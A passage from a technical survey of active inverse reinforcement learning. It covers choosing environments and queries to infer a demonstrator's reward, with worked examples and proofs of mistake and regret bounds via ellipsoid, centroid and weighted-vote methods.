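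The learner did best without the warm-up, although the theorem requires one. Villin and colleagues suggest that a learner without a warm-up may naturally start with dynamics that reveal something new, and so collect the necessary information anyway.

In a second experiment, the list contained 100 random mazes with 49 squares each, and the demonstrator received a reward for reaching one of three goals and waiting there. Without a warm-up, the active learner needed 20 trajectories to match what cycling achieved with 100, one from each maze. The active learner with a warm-up caught up with the variant without one after about 60 trajectories.

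All these experiments used simulated demonstrators. In the 2026 experiments, the demonstrator also behaved exactly as the learner assumed, with the temperature the learner had been given, so those results show how well the rules work when the learner's model of the demonstrator is right.

### Can an unsolvable maze teach anything?

The two more recent papers, which share the authors Villin and Dimitrakakis, disagree about mazes in which the demonstrator can't reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues criticize random mazes partly because some are unsolvable and "yield no information at all." Villin and colleagues, however, report that their rule often selects unsolvable mazes.

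The learner's assumptions about the demonstrator explain much of the difference. Suppose walls block off every goal, but the demonstrator can still move around many empty squares, all worth 0. If she is perfectly optimal, she is indifferent and may do anything, including standing still. If she does stand still, the learner can infer that no reachable square is enough better than hers to be worth the walk, but can't tell whether the others are just as good or much worse.

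An entropy-regularized demonstrator in the same maze must choose all her actions equally often. At the temperature of 0.05 used in the 2026 experiment, she would choose an action worth 0.05 more than another about 2.7 times as often. The learner can therefore infer from equal frequencies that all the empty squares the demonstrator can reach are worth the same.

A demonstrator who can reach a goal spends much of her time waiting there, so she reveals less about the other squares than one who wanders around all of them. This matters because the learner isn't told in advance that those squares are empty. In the 2026 mazes, it has to estimate a separate reward for each of 245 state-action pairs, most of which don't involve a goal. If it overestimated the reward of an empty square, it could plan a bad route in another maze.

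However, the assumed demonstrator can't be the whole explanation. Kleine Buening and colleagues also modeled their maze demonstrator as choosing better actions more often and picking at random among equally good ones. In an open maze without a reachable goal, she would wander too, and their Bayesian learner could draw much the same conclusion. She would also tend to avoid any lava within reach, which would help the learner locate it.

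Their statement is correct for a narrower kind of unsolvable maze, in which the demonstrator is walled in so tightly that her actions have no effect. One environment in their continuous maze task is like this. The agent is disabled and can't move, so no demonstrator could reveal anything. The curvature matrix for such an environment is zero, and a learner using Villin and colleagues' rule would also avoid it. An environment is therefore informative if the demonstrator's choices affect where she goes, even when she can't get what she wants.

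The two rules also weight this kind of information differently. A learner that chooses by expected loss has little reason to choose an open, unsolvable maze once it is fairly sure that no policy there is much better than any other, but one that chooses by information gain may return to the maze if it is still the best source of information about the empty squares.

### The cost of computing a choice

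All these rules reduce the number of demonstrations needed by doing more computation. Under the 2016 rule, a learner considering 10 mazes and 1,000 sampled rewards may have to solve 10,000 planning problems per round, one for each pair of maze and reward. It then has to count how many of the sampled rewards each resulting policy would rule out.

The 2024 rule needs more computation per round as demonstrations accumulate. In the version for larger problems, each round adds a reward estimate, and the learner must find an optimal policy for every estimate in every environment it considers. With 10 environments, round 100 would require solving about 1,000 planning problems. In the robot tasks, a run of 5 rounds took between half a day and a full day on one machine, even though the learner considered only 5 sampled environments at a time.

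The search is easier if the designer can change the transitions in each state independently, because the learner doesn't have to test complete environments one by one. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a method that picks the most revealing transitions state by state while updating its value estimates. A learner can also consider a new, small set of environments in each round, so people only need to build a few at a time.

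Villin and colleagues' rule adds the least computation. Estimating the reward already requires the optimal policy for the current estimate in each available environment, and the learner can reuse these policies to compute the curvature matrices, so choosing the next environment requires no extra planning. Estimating the reward still takes a lot of computation, since each step of the optimization involves planning in every environment demonstrated so far. Villin and colleagues have tested the method only in small environments where the learner can compute optimal policies exactly. They suggest that a single policy that takes the dynamics as an input could reduce the computation for long lists of environments.

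## Choosing questions instead of environments

When changing the environment is impossible or very expensive, a learner can still choose which questions to ask the demonstrator. In a state query, the learner names a state and the demonstrator shows what she would do there. In a reward-design query, the learner offers her several candidate rewards for a machine in that environment, and she picks the one that produces the behavior she likes best. State queries can reveal at most her complete policy in that environment, which is consistent with many rewards. Reward-design queries can reveal more because they also show how she ranks behavior she would never demonstrate.

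### Asking what she would do

*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) lets the learner choose the states in which it samples the demonstrator's policy, so that it needs fewer samples. The learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards. Each reward implies action probabilities in every state, so the learner also has a distribution over those probabilities. It queries the state where the distribution over action probabilities has the highest entropy, meaning the demonstrator's policy is most uncertain there.

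A learner can be unsure of the demonstrator's policy and still know the best action. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and then acting optimally. The learner knows that the inverse temperature β is 2.

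In the first state, one action is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 1. The demonstrator takes the better action 99.97 percent of the time if it is worth 5 and 99.9994 percent of the time if it is worth 7. The learner's belief about which of these policies the demonstrator follows has an entropy of 1 bit. In the second state, each of the two actions is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise. The learner doesn't know which action is better there, but the entropy is only 0.86 bits. The learner therefore queries the first state, where no answer could improve its policy. Rounding the demonstrator's action probabilities to whole percentages would avoid this particular mistake.

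In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), the learner queries the state where its current policy might do worst. It finds the most probable reward and plans the optimal policy for it. It then samples many plausible rewards and calculates how much this policy would lose under each of them from each starting state. The value at risk is a high quantile of these losses. At the 0.9 quantile, for example, the true loss has at most a 10 percent chance of being larger. The learner queries the state with the highest value at risk and stops once this value is below a tolerance ε in every state.

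In one of Brown and colleagues' grids, a learner using the entropy rule asked twice about states beside the same blue squares. The demonstrator couldn't avoid the blue squares from those states, so the second question was of little use. The value-at-risk learner asked about a state next to a yellow square instead.

### One round with numbers

Another example from Bajgar and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. In state X, one of the actions "left" and "right" has a reward of 2, the other has a reward of −2, and both lead to state Y. In Y, one action has a reward of 10, the other has a reward of −10, and both end the task. The learner knows everything except which action has the positive reward in each state, so it starts with four equally likely reward functions. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5.

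All four rewards are equally probable, so suppose the learner plans to go left in both states. Starting in Y, it has a 1/2 chance of being wrong and losing 20. Starting in X, it loses 4 if it is wrong about X and another 0.9 × 20 = 18 if it is wrong about Y, and it has a 1/4 chance of being wrong about both. Both probabilities are above 10 percent, so the value at risk is 22 in X and 20 in Y, and the learner queries X.

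If the demonstrator goes left, the chance that the learner is wrong about X falls from 50 to 12 percent, because she goes left 88 percent of the time when left is better and 12 percent of the time when it is worse. The table shows the rest of the process, assuming she picks the better action each time.

| Queries so far | Chance of being wrong in X | Chance of being wrong in Y | Value at risk from X | Value at risk from Y |
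|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 22 | 20 |
| X | 12% | 50% | 18 | 20 |
| X, Y | 12% | below 0.01% | 4 | 0 |
| X, Y, X | 2% | below 0.01% | 0 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 5, the learner stops after two queries, but a single query in Y would have been enough. If the task is equally likely to start in either state, the learner's expected loss is initially 10.5. The answer in X reduces it only to 9.7, while an answer in Y would have reduced it to 1.0. Under the rule, the learner queried X first because the loss from X includes the loss from a later mistake in Y.

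### A guarantee for noisy answers

Bajgar and colleagues therefore look at the immediate loss from each action, assuming optimal behavior afterwards. In the example, this loss is at most 4 in X and 20 in Y. They aim for a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning its loss stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The method, PAC-EIG, compares the learner's planned action in each state with every alternative. The planned action is correct if the alternative is no better, approximately correct if the alternative is better by less than (1 − γ)ε, and incorrect otherwise. The learner doesn't know which label applies to each comparison, so it makes the query from which it expects to learn the most about the labels.

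The proof has three steps. If no policy meets the PAC goal yet, there must be a state where the learner's planned action has at least a δ/|S| chance of losing (1 − γ)ε or more. The demonstrator would answer differently there depending on whether the planned action is right or wrong, so a query yields at least a certain amount of information,

g = δ·(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4·|A|²·(|A| − 1)³·|S|).

The labels contain at most h = ln 3·|S|·|A|·(|A| − 1) nats of information, so the expected number of queries is at most h/g.

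Bajgar and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning with a demonstrator who makes mistakes. The bound is far too loose to predict how many queries a learner will need. For the two-state example with ε = 5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 29,000 queries, although one is enough.

They also tested the method in simulated grids with random rewards. One version weights each state by how often the learner's policy visits it. In a 10-by-10 grid with only two possible starting states, this version reached zero loss by the 50th query. The unweighted version did about as well as Brown and colleagues' rule, so the weighting seems to explain the improvement. In an 8-by-8 grid where the task could start anywhere, Brown and colleagues' rule roughly matched the new methods.

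### When the learner must also explore

The rules so far assume that the learner knows the dynamics and can ask about any state. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) drops both assumptions. The learner has to travel through an unfamiliar environment. In each state it reaches, it sees the expert's recommended action and finds out where its own action leads. It needs both because the expert's recommendation depends on the dynamics as well as the reward. In the paper's illustration, a person may recommend the path to a carrot even though she would rather have the treasure, because the treasure is very hard to reach.

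The learner keeps a confidence interval for the reward of each action a in each state s at each step h. The width of the interval is

(H − h)·R_max·min(1, 2·√(2ℓ/n)),

where H is the number of steps in an episode, R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the learner has tried a in s at that step, and ℓ is a term that grows slowly with n. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 90 percent confidence, the learner must try an action about 175 times at a given step before the interval starts to shrink. Halving its width then takes roughly four times as many tries.

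The algorithm, AceIRL, plans its exploration to shrink these intervals, concentrating on policies that could still be optimal. In a simulation with four paths, it needed 10,780 samples on average to find a reasonably good policy, compared with 17,840 for random exploration. A learner that could sample any state without traveling there needed 1,900.

AceIRL estimates the consistent set. Lindner and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every reward in the true consistent set has a counterpart in the estimated set that leads to similarly good policies, and vice versa. Exploration ends when the estimate is accurate enough, even if the set contains many different rewards.

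### What a complete policy leaves open

A corridor shows how large the set can be. Rooms A, B and C lie in a row, and an optimal demonstrator can stay where she is or move to a neighboring room. State queries in all three rooms reveal that she always heads for C and stays there. Let γ = 0.8, and suppose the learner knows that the rewards of A and C are 0 and 1, so that only the reward b of room B is unknown.

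If we leave out the factor (1 − γ), staying in C is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. From A, going through B to C is worth b + 4, which is better than staying in A whenever b is above −4. In B or C, she prefers C as long as b is at most 1. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so every possible value of b fits her complete policy, and no further state query in this corridor would help to tell whether room B is pleasant or unpleasant.

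Now suppose someone opens a room D, worth 0, that also connects A to C. The demonstrator goes through B if b is positive and through D if it is negative, so the choice reveals the sign of b. This works because the ambiguity was experimental. Kleine Buening and colleagues similarly distinguish state queries, which mainly remove uncertainty about the expert's policy in particular states, from new dynamics, which let the learner see the same state under different conditions.

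A demonstrator who chooses partly at random would reveal b even in the original corridor, provided the learner knows her temperature and knows that her reward depends only on the state. If the reward may also depend on the action, one environment is again not enough, no matter how many queries the learner makes.

### Asking which reward she would choose

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) starts from how engineers usually write rewards. A designer tries a reward, watches what the machine does, and adjusts the reward until the behavior looks right. The resulting reward is only a proxy for what she wants and may fail in a new environment.

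The paper's example is Alice, who is designing a reward for an assistant that buys flights. To her, a stop is as bad as paying an extra $5 and an overnight leg is as bad as paying an extra $3. Suppose the training environment has three flights:

| Price | Stop | Overnight leg | Total cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | Yes | Yes | 14 |
| $7 | No | Yes | 10 |
| $8 | Yes | No | 13 |

Her first reward counts only the price, so the assistant buys the $6 flight. After she adds a penalty of 5 for a stop, the assistant buys the $7 flight, and she is satisfied. She has forgotten about overnight legs, and nothing in this environment reminds her of them.

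The learner treats her chosen reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that she picks a proxy w from the options with a probability proportional to

exp(β × true value of the behavior that w produces in the training environment).

Suppose the learner already knows how she feels about prices and stops, and considers overnight penalties of 0 and 3 equally likely. Let β = 1. If she can choose a reward that leads to buying any of the three flights, she will almost certainly pick one that leads to buying the $7 flight, whichever penalty is correct. Seeing that choice lowers the learner's probability for a penalty of 3 only from 50 to 49 percent.

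A smaller query is much more informative because it leaves out Alice's favorite flight. The learner asks her to choose between two rewards that ignore stops. One counts only the price and leads to the $6 flight. The other also includes an overnight penalty of 3 and leads to the $8 flight. She would pick the second reward 73 percent of the time if her true penalty is 3 and 12 percent of the time if it is 0. If she picks it, the probability that her penalty is 3 rises to 86 percent.

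The learner picks the query with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her true reward. The gain is 0.30 bits for the choice between the $6 and $8 flights, 0.02 bits for the choice between the $7 and $8 flights, and zero for the choice between the $6 and $7 flights, because both have an overnight leg.

Reward-design queries can also settle the question about room B without a new door. The person chooses between a reward that makes a machine stay in A and one that makes it go from A to B and stay there. She prefers the second exactly when b is positive. A demonstration compares her best policy with all others, but a reward-design query can compare any two policies that the candidate rewards produce.

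Mindermann and colleagues tested two forms of query. In a discrete query, the human picks from a short list of rewards, which the learner builds by repeatedly adding the most informative candidate. In a feature query, the human sets the weights of one or a few features, perhaps with sliders, while the learner fixes the others, which makes the effect of each change easier to judge.

The experiments used simulated humans who behaved exactly as the learner's model assumed. In each experiment, the learner made 20 queries in one training environment and then planned in 100 new ones. One domain involved choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and the other was a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five queries, even randomly chosen small queries led to better results in the new environments than repeatedly asking for the best reward overall. Actively choosing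 the queries improved the results further, and the quick method of building them did as well as a search through 10,000 random queries.

The learner could also use queries about simpler, linear rewards to infer a reward with interactions between features. But when it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear too, it became confident yet performed badly in new environments.

No query of this kind can reveal the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment. For example, if the environment has no lava, no two policies differ in how much lava they cross. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new environments to fix this, citing Amin and colleagues' work.

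### Asking for a better reward in a new environment

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) makes choosing environments part of reward design. The learner proposes an environment, and the designer revises her reward until the machine behaves well there. In one version, the revised reward must also work in all earlier environments, while in the other it only has to work in the new one. The learner then updates its beliefs with the same model of the designer and proposes another environment.

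The method picks the environment with the highest expected information gain, which is usually one where the current reward fails. The plausible rewards mostly agree on environments the designer has already handled. They disagree on environments that require a trade-off she has not yet had to make, which her current reward may well get wrong.

He and Dragan tested their method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane and whose reward had six weighted features. With simulated designers, the method led to lower losses in new environments than proposing random environments or the most crowded ones. One informative case was a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, where the current reward made the car crash.

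They also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who each went through four rounds of design. The researchers counted violations such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The experts' rewards caused the fewest violations on average when the learner chose environments by information gain. Some proposed environments caused subtler problems, including near misses that broke none of the rules and so would not have been found by a search for violations alone.

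In He and Dragan's model, the revised reward counts as evidence only through the trajectory it produces, so it works much like a demonstration of good driving in the new environment. The method needs a set of possible environments that includes the kinds the car will encounter later, and a simulator or model to test them in.

### Comparing the questions

Brown and colleagues tested one more kind of question, a critique. The learner shows what it would do from the state with the highest value at risk, and the human marks the good and bad parts.

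| Question | What the human does | What the answers can reveal | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State query | Acts in a state that the learner names | At most her complete policy in this environment | Sampling plausible rewards and planning for each |
| Critique | Marks good and bad parts of the learner's behavior | Which behavior she accepts, including some she would never show | The same, plus working out what her marks imply |
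| Choice between rewards | Compares the behavior that each reward produces | How she ranks the behavior that is possible in this environment | Planning for each candidate reward, which the learner can do in advance |
| Revised reward | Adjusts a reward until it works in a new environment | What she considers good behavior there | Planning for every sampled reward in every environment considered |

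State queries need the least explanation, but they can be unnatural. Bajgar and colleagues point out that a driver may find it easier to drive in a simulator for a while than to label unrelated snapshots. A critique only requires her to recognize good behavior, not produce it. Choosing between rewards is difficult when they lead to very different kinds of bad behavior, so Mindermann and colleagues introduced feature queries. Revising a reward takes the most skill, and He and Dragan gave their experts ten minutes just to get used to the features.

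Computing time also varies widely. In Brown and colleagues' grids, their method took 0.01 seconds to choose each query, while an older critique method that maximizes information gain took 866 seconds. The older method learned more from each critique, so it may still be better when the human's time is valuable but she can wait between queries. Mindermann and colleagues' most computationally demanding feature queries took a few seconds each on one graphics processor.

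Given what each type of question can reveal, a sensible order would be to start with state queries, then use choices between rewards for the trade-offs that her policy leaves unresolved, and build a new environment only for features that the current one lacks. The experiments described here don't test this order, because none compares state queries with reward-design queries on the same problem.

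## How many mistakes are unavoidable when tasks arrive from outside

A learner that cannot choose its tasks or its questions has to act first and learn from its mistakes, because the human demonstrates only when the learner's policy loses more than ε. Amin and colleagues prove that a learner can keep its number of mistakes below a fixed limit however many tasks arrive, even if an adversary picks them. For nine unknown rewards and ε = 0.1, their limit is about 860 mistakes.

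### Each task as a choice among vectors

A policy's value is the dot product of its occupancy vector with θ⋆ + R, so the proof can treat a task as a set of vectors plus a known R, without actions or transition probabilities. The learner has to pick the vector with the highest value.

One coordinate is redundant. The share of time spent in the reference state is 1 minus all the other shares, and its intrinsic reward is 0 by convention, so a policy's value is

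R(s_ref) + Σ (θ⋆(s) + R(s) − R(s_ref))·η(s),

where the sum runs over the other states. The term R(s_ref) is the same for every policy. The learner can subtract it from the task reward everywhere, drop the reference state, and work in d = |S| − 1 dimensions. Let x be the shortened occupancy vector, whose entries are never negative and add up to at most 1. In the corridor from A to C, with A as the reference state, the walk to C becomes the point (0.2, 0.8), and staying in A becomes (0, 0).

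The menu can be very large, since ten states with four actions each allow more than a million policies. The learner doesn't have to list them, because finding the best vector for a given reward is an ordinary planning problem. The limit on mistakes depends only on d and ε.

The same reduction works when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed and distance to other cars, and the number of states then no longer matters. The guarantee is slightly weaker because feature averages don't have to add up to 1. If each feature lies between −1 and 1, the learner has to divide the vectors by d to keep them within the same bounds. This also divides every loss by d, so a tolerance of ε becomes ε/d in the formulas below.

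### The ellipsoid algorithm

The learner keeps a region that is certain to contain θ⋆ and acts as if the region's center were the true reward. The region is always an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions, which is easy to store and update. Algorithm 1 of Amin and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start with the smallest ellipsoid that contains every possible reward. The possible rewards fill a cube from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, so this ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d around zero.
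2. When a task arrives, take the center c and choose the policy whose vector x maximizes (c + R) · x.
3. If the human is satisfied, leave the ellipsoid unchanged.
4. After a mistake, compare her vector x⋆ with the learner's. Let v = x⋆ − x, and keep only the half of the ellipsoid where (θ − c) · v ≥ 0.
5. Enclose this half in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it, and use the new center in the next task.

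Step 5 has a simple standard formula for d of at least 2. Describe the old ellipsoid as all θ with (θ − c)ᵀA⁻¹(θ − c) ≤ 1, where A is a matrix that records how far it extends in each direction, and let g = Av/√(vᵀAv). The new center and matrix are

c′ = c + g/(d + 1) and A′ = d²/(d² − 1) · (A − 2ggᵀ/(d + 1)).

An update takes a number of arithmetic operations proportional to d², however many mistakes came before it.

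An example with two unknown rewards shows how the algorithm works. Let A be the reference state, and let θ⋆ be 0.3 in B and −0.6 in C, as in the binary search example. The learner starts with a circle of candidate rewards with radius 1.41 and center (0, 0). The first task offers a choice between staying in A and settling in B, with a task reward of −0.1 in B. The learner values B at 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, so it stays in A. The true value of B is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so with ε = 0.1 this is a mistake, and the human goes to B. The cut removes every candidate that is negative in B, and the new ellipse has its center at (0.47, 0). If the same task comes back, the learner goes to B.

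To keep the region's shape simple, the algorithm lets the new ellipse include some rewards it had already ruled out. The ellipse runs from −0.47 to 1.41 in the B direction, so it includes negative values that the cut had just removed. In the C direction it reaches ±1.63, beyond both the original circle and the square of possible rewards. The cut removed half the circle's area, but the new ellipse is only 23 percent smaller than the circle.

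The center can end up outside the cube. When it does, Amin and colleagues cut through the center along a coordinate that is out of range and enclose the remainder again, repeating until the center is back inside. These extra cuts require no mistakes, because θ⋆ is already known to lie in the cube.

### Why the mistakes run out

The proof compares how fast the ellipsoid shrinks with how small it can get.

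A mistake means that the human's policy beats the learner's by more than ε, so (θ⋆ + R) · v > ε. The learner chose its policy because it looked at least as good under the center, so (c + R) · v ≤ 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

(θ⋆ − c) · v > ε.

The true reward is therefore always in the half that the learner keeps. The task reward R cancels, so an adversary gains nothing by making it large.

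Each cut also shrinks the ellipsoid. By a standard result from linear programming, the smallest ellipsoid containing half of another has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times its volume. For d = 9 this factor is about 0.951, so every mistake removes at least about 4.9 percent of the volume.

The volume cannot shrink forever, because no cut removes rewards very close to θ⋆. Suppose a cut removes some reward θ. Then (θ − c) · v < 0, and combining this with the inequality above gives (θ⋆ − θ) · v > ε. The entries of x⋆ and x each add up to at most 1, so the absolute values of the entries of v add up to at most 2. Therefore θ must differ from θ⋆ by more than ε/2 in at least one coordinate, and no cut can remove any part of the cube that extends ε/2 from θ⋆ in each direction. If θ⋆ is in a corner of the original cube, part of this smaller cube lies outside it, but the part inside always contains a cube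 with sides of length ε/2, and therefore a ball of radius ε/4.

The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius √d and always contains a ball of radius ε/4. The ratio of these two volumes is (4√d/ε)^d. If M is the number of mistakes, then M/(2(d + 1)) ≤ d·ln(4√d/ε), so

M ≤ 2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε).

Theorem 2 of Amin and colleagues states this bound as O(d² log(d/ε)). With d = 9 and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the bound is 180 × ln 120, or about 860 mistakes. Halving the tolerance adds only about 125. With nine features instead of nine states, the effective tolerance is smaller, which raises the bound from about 860 to about 1,260.

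The limit is this high partly because the proof is loose. Comparing the starting ball with the surviving cube, instead of the ball inside it, lowers the limit to about 760. The limit also doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen. An adversary can send a million familiar tasks before the first one that exposes an error, so a long run without mistakes is no evidence that the learner has found θ⋆.

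### An adversary that makes every guess a coin toss

In Theorem 3, Amin and colleagues describe an adversary that forces any learner, even a randomized one, to make at least a constant multiple of d·log(1/ε) mistakes.

In each task of this construction, the person starts in the reference state, worth 0, and can either stay there or move permanently to one other state, j. The learner only has to decide whether θ⋆(j) + R(j) is positive. The adversary draws each θ⋆(j) at random between −1 and 1 and presents the tasks in phases, with one task for each state j per phase.

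In the first phase R is zero, so the learner has to guess the sign of each θ⋆(j) without evidence and is wrong about half the time. It learns from its correct guesses too, since there are only two options and it can tell from the human's satisfaction which one is acceptable. After this phase the learner knows roughly which half of the interval contains each reward.

The adversary then uses R to center the remaining interval on zero again. If θ⋆(j) is between 0 and 1, the adversary sets R(j) = −0.5, so the total is between −0.5 and 0.5. What the learner found out in the first phase no longer helps it predict the sign, and its guess is again no better than chance. The next phase narrows the interval to a width of 0.5, and the adversary recenters it again.

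After about log₂(1/ε) phases, the intervals are so short that a wrong guess loses less than ε and no longer counts as a mistake. Part of each interval lies so close to zero that a wrong guess there doesn't count either, so the proof gets only d/4 mistakes per phase on average, instead of d/2. The full proof also accounts for what the learner can infer from the tolerance itself, and it guarantees this average for ⌊log₂(2/(5ε))⌋ phases. With d = 9 and ε = 0.1, that is two phases and 4.5 mistakes in total.

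These are averages over the adversary's random draws. At least one θ⋆ must lead to at least the average number of mistakes, so for every learner there is a person and a sequence of tasks that force this many. The forks need only two actions, so the result applies to ordinary environments as well as to abstract menus of vectors.

This is consistent with the result that log₂(1/ε) demonstrations are enough for a learner that chooses its own tasks. Both results involve the same questions. For a state worth 0.3, the adversary sets R to 0, then −0.5, then −0.25, the same values that the learner chose for state B in its own binary search. But when the learner chooses the tasks, it gets d answers from each demonstration and never has to guess, whereas the adversary asks one question per task and makes the learner guess before revealing the answer. For nine states and ε = 0.1, the learner's search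 takes 4 demonstrations, which contain 36 answers. The adversary can spread such questions over dozens of tasks, and the learner will get many of them wrong.

### Removing the extra factor of d

The upper bound on the number of mistakes grows with d² and the lower bound with d, so either a better algorithm could make fewer mistakes or a stronger adversary could force more. Most of the gap comes from the algorithm's use of ellipsoids. Each mistake rules out half of the current ellipsoid, but the new ellipsoid drawn around the remaining half is almost as large as the old one. In nine dimensions, its volume is guaranteed to be only 4.9 percent smaller.

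Suppose the learner keeps exactly the part of the original cube that remains after the cuts, without enclosing it in a larger shape. This region has flat faces, and each mistake adds one. The learner acts on the region's centroid, the average of all its points. By Grünbaum's theorem, any flat cut through the centroid of a convex region leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37 percent, on each side. Each mistake therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the volume, about 63.2 percent.

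The rest of the proof carries over. The subtraction that puts θ⋆ in the kept half works for any point on which the learner acts, and so does the argument that a cube with sides of ε/2 survives. The volume starts at 2^d and can't fall below (ε/2)^d, so

M ≤ d·ln(4/ε) / (−ln(1 − 1/e)) ≈ 2.2·d·ln(4/ε).

With d = 9 and ε = 0.1, the limit falls from about 860 mistakes to 72. The new limit matches the adversary's bound up to a constant factor, so the worst-case number of unavoidable mistakes is of order d·log(1/ε).

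The drawback is the computation. There is no simple formula for the centroid of a region with many faces, and a learner would normally estimate it by averaging random points from the region. An estimate is good enough if it is close. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, give a version of Grünbaum's theorem for cuts that miss the centroid by a distance t. The smaller side still has at least

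1/e − 2t(d + 1)/w

of the volume, where w is the region's width at right angles to the cut. In nine dimensions, a learner that stays within 0.6 percent of the width removes at least a quarter of the region after each mistake, and its limit is about 115 mistakes instead of 72.

### Counting lost value instead of mistakes

In this protocol, a loss of 0.11 and a loss of 2 each count as one mistake, and a loss just below ε doesn't count at all. A separate line of research instead measures the learner's regret, which is its total loss over all T tasks.

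Gollapudi and colleagues use a navigation service as their example. Routes differ in travel time, traffic, number of turns and distance. The service recommends a route without access to the user's weights on these features, then receives the route she takes as feedback. Mathematically, this is the same choice among vectors, with a hidden θ⋆ and usually no task reward. Other papers call it contextual recommendation or online inverse linear optimization.

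Unlike in the 2017 protocol, the human shows her choice in every round but never says whether the learner's choice was good enough. If the two choices differ, the learner can't tell a serious error from a near tie.

This makes the cutting methods harder to justify. If the learner cuts after every disagreement, the cuts never remove θ⋆, but a near tie may leave it at the edge of the remaining region and cut off part of the small cube around it. After many near ties in one direction, the region might be 1 unit long and a millionth of a unit wide. Its volume is then tiny, but the next task may depend on the long direction, along which the learner still knows almost nothing about θ⋆. Gollapudi and colleagues point out that standard cutting methods have this weakness in general. These methods quickly find one cut close to the hidden point, but they don't guarantee that later cuts will also be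 close.

Their solution is to thicken the region by including all points within 1/T of it, and have the learner act on the centroid of this larger set. The larger set always has at least the volume of a ball of radius 1/T. When the region is wider than about 44·d/T in the direction of a cut, the cut removes at least a tenth of the thickened volume, so this can happen only about d·log T times. In the remaining rounds the region is narrower, and the learner loses at most about 44·d/T per round, or 44·d over all T rounds. The regret is therefore of order d·log T.

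### How the bound on total loss fell

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider started this line of work in 2017 with a learner whose regret is of order √T. It uses ordinary online gradient descent. After each round, it moves its estimate a small step toward the human's choice and away from its own. This takes little computation, but the total loss can keep growing with the number of tasks. Sakaue, Tsuchiya, Bao and Oki explain in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) why a better rate was possible. Regret of order √T is the best possible guarantee for linear losses in general, but here the feedback is an optimal choice for the same θ⋆ that determines the losses, so it contains more information.

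Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, use that information. Their learner tracks the region where θ⋆ may be and chooses actions using the center of the smallest ball around it, which reduces the regret to order d⁴·log T. Gollapudi and colleagues improve this to d·log T with the thickened centroid. Both methods slow down over time because every round can add constraints to the region. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* reaches d·log T with computation per round that doesn't grow with T.

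That method still has to project its estimate back into the set of possible rewards. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) avoids the projection by using the fact that doubling all of the learner's estimated rewards doesn't change which option looks best. This shortcut does not apply directly to the repeated problem with task rewards, because doubling the estimate of θ⋆ while R stays fixed can change which policy maximizes their sum.

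#### Getting rid of the dependence on T

All but one of the bounds so far grow with the number of tasks. Gollapudi and colleagues also showed that acting on the center of the largest ellipsoid inside the region gives a regret bound that does not depend on the number of tasks. But this bound is of order exp(d·log d), which is extremely large even for moderate d. They left open whether the method's true regret is much smaller.

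The mistake bounds suggest that a much smaller finite limit is possible. Suppose a learner makes at most about d mistakes that cost more than 1/2, at most 2d that cost more than 1/4, at most 3d that cost more than 1/8, and so on. If no single loss exceeds 1, its total loss is at most

d·(1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2d.

As the tolerance ε shrinks, the number of mistakes grows, but the loss from each mistake shrinks faster. Meeting all these limits with one learner is difficult because the centroid method above works only for a single ε chosen in advance.

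Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, solved this with a weighted vote. For each tolerance 2^(−j), the learner makes a finite list of candidate rewards, dense enough that at least one predicts the loss of every option to within half the tolerance. An option's score is the total weight of the candidates under which it is nearly optimal, and the learner recommends the option with the highest score. After seeing the human's choice, the learner deletes every candidate under which that choice is not nearly optimal. It then doubles the weight of each remaining candidate under which its own recommendation was not nearly optimal.

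The total weight can't grow. The learner deletes the candidates that approve only of its own option, and these weigh at least as much as the candidates whose weight doubles, because the learner's option had at least as much support as the human's. The candidate closest to θ⋆ is never deleted, and its weight doubles whenever the loss exceeds 2^(−j). That weight starts at 2^(−j)/N, where N is the number of candidates on its list, and can never exceed 1, so there are at most log₂ N + j such losses. For d unknown rewards, log₂ N is of order d·j, which gives the pattern of limits above and a total loss of order d.

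This learner doesn't need feedback on whether its own choice was good enough. It never estimates θ⋆, and the option that wins the vote may not be optimal under any single reward. The lists are so long that the number of candidates can grow like T^d.

#### Cheap methods with finite loss

Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, achieved the same order of regret with about d² arithmetic operations per round. Their learner keeps a point p as its estimate and a matrix H that records how much it has learned in each direction. H starts as the identity matrix. If v is the direction from the learner's choice to the human's, scaled to length 1, the update is

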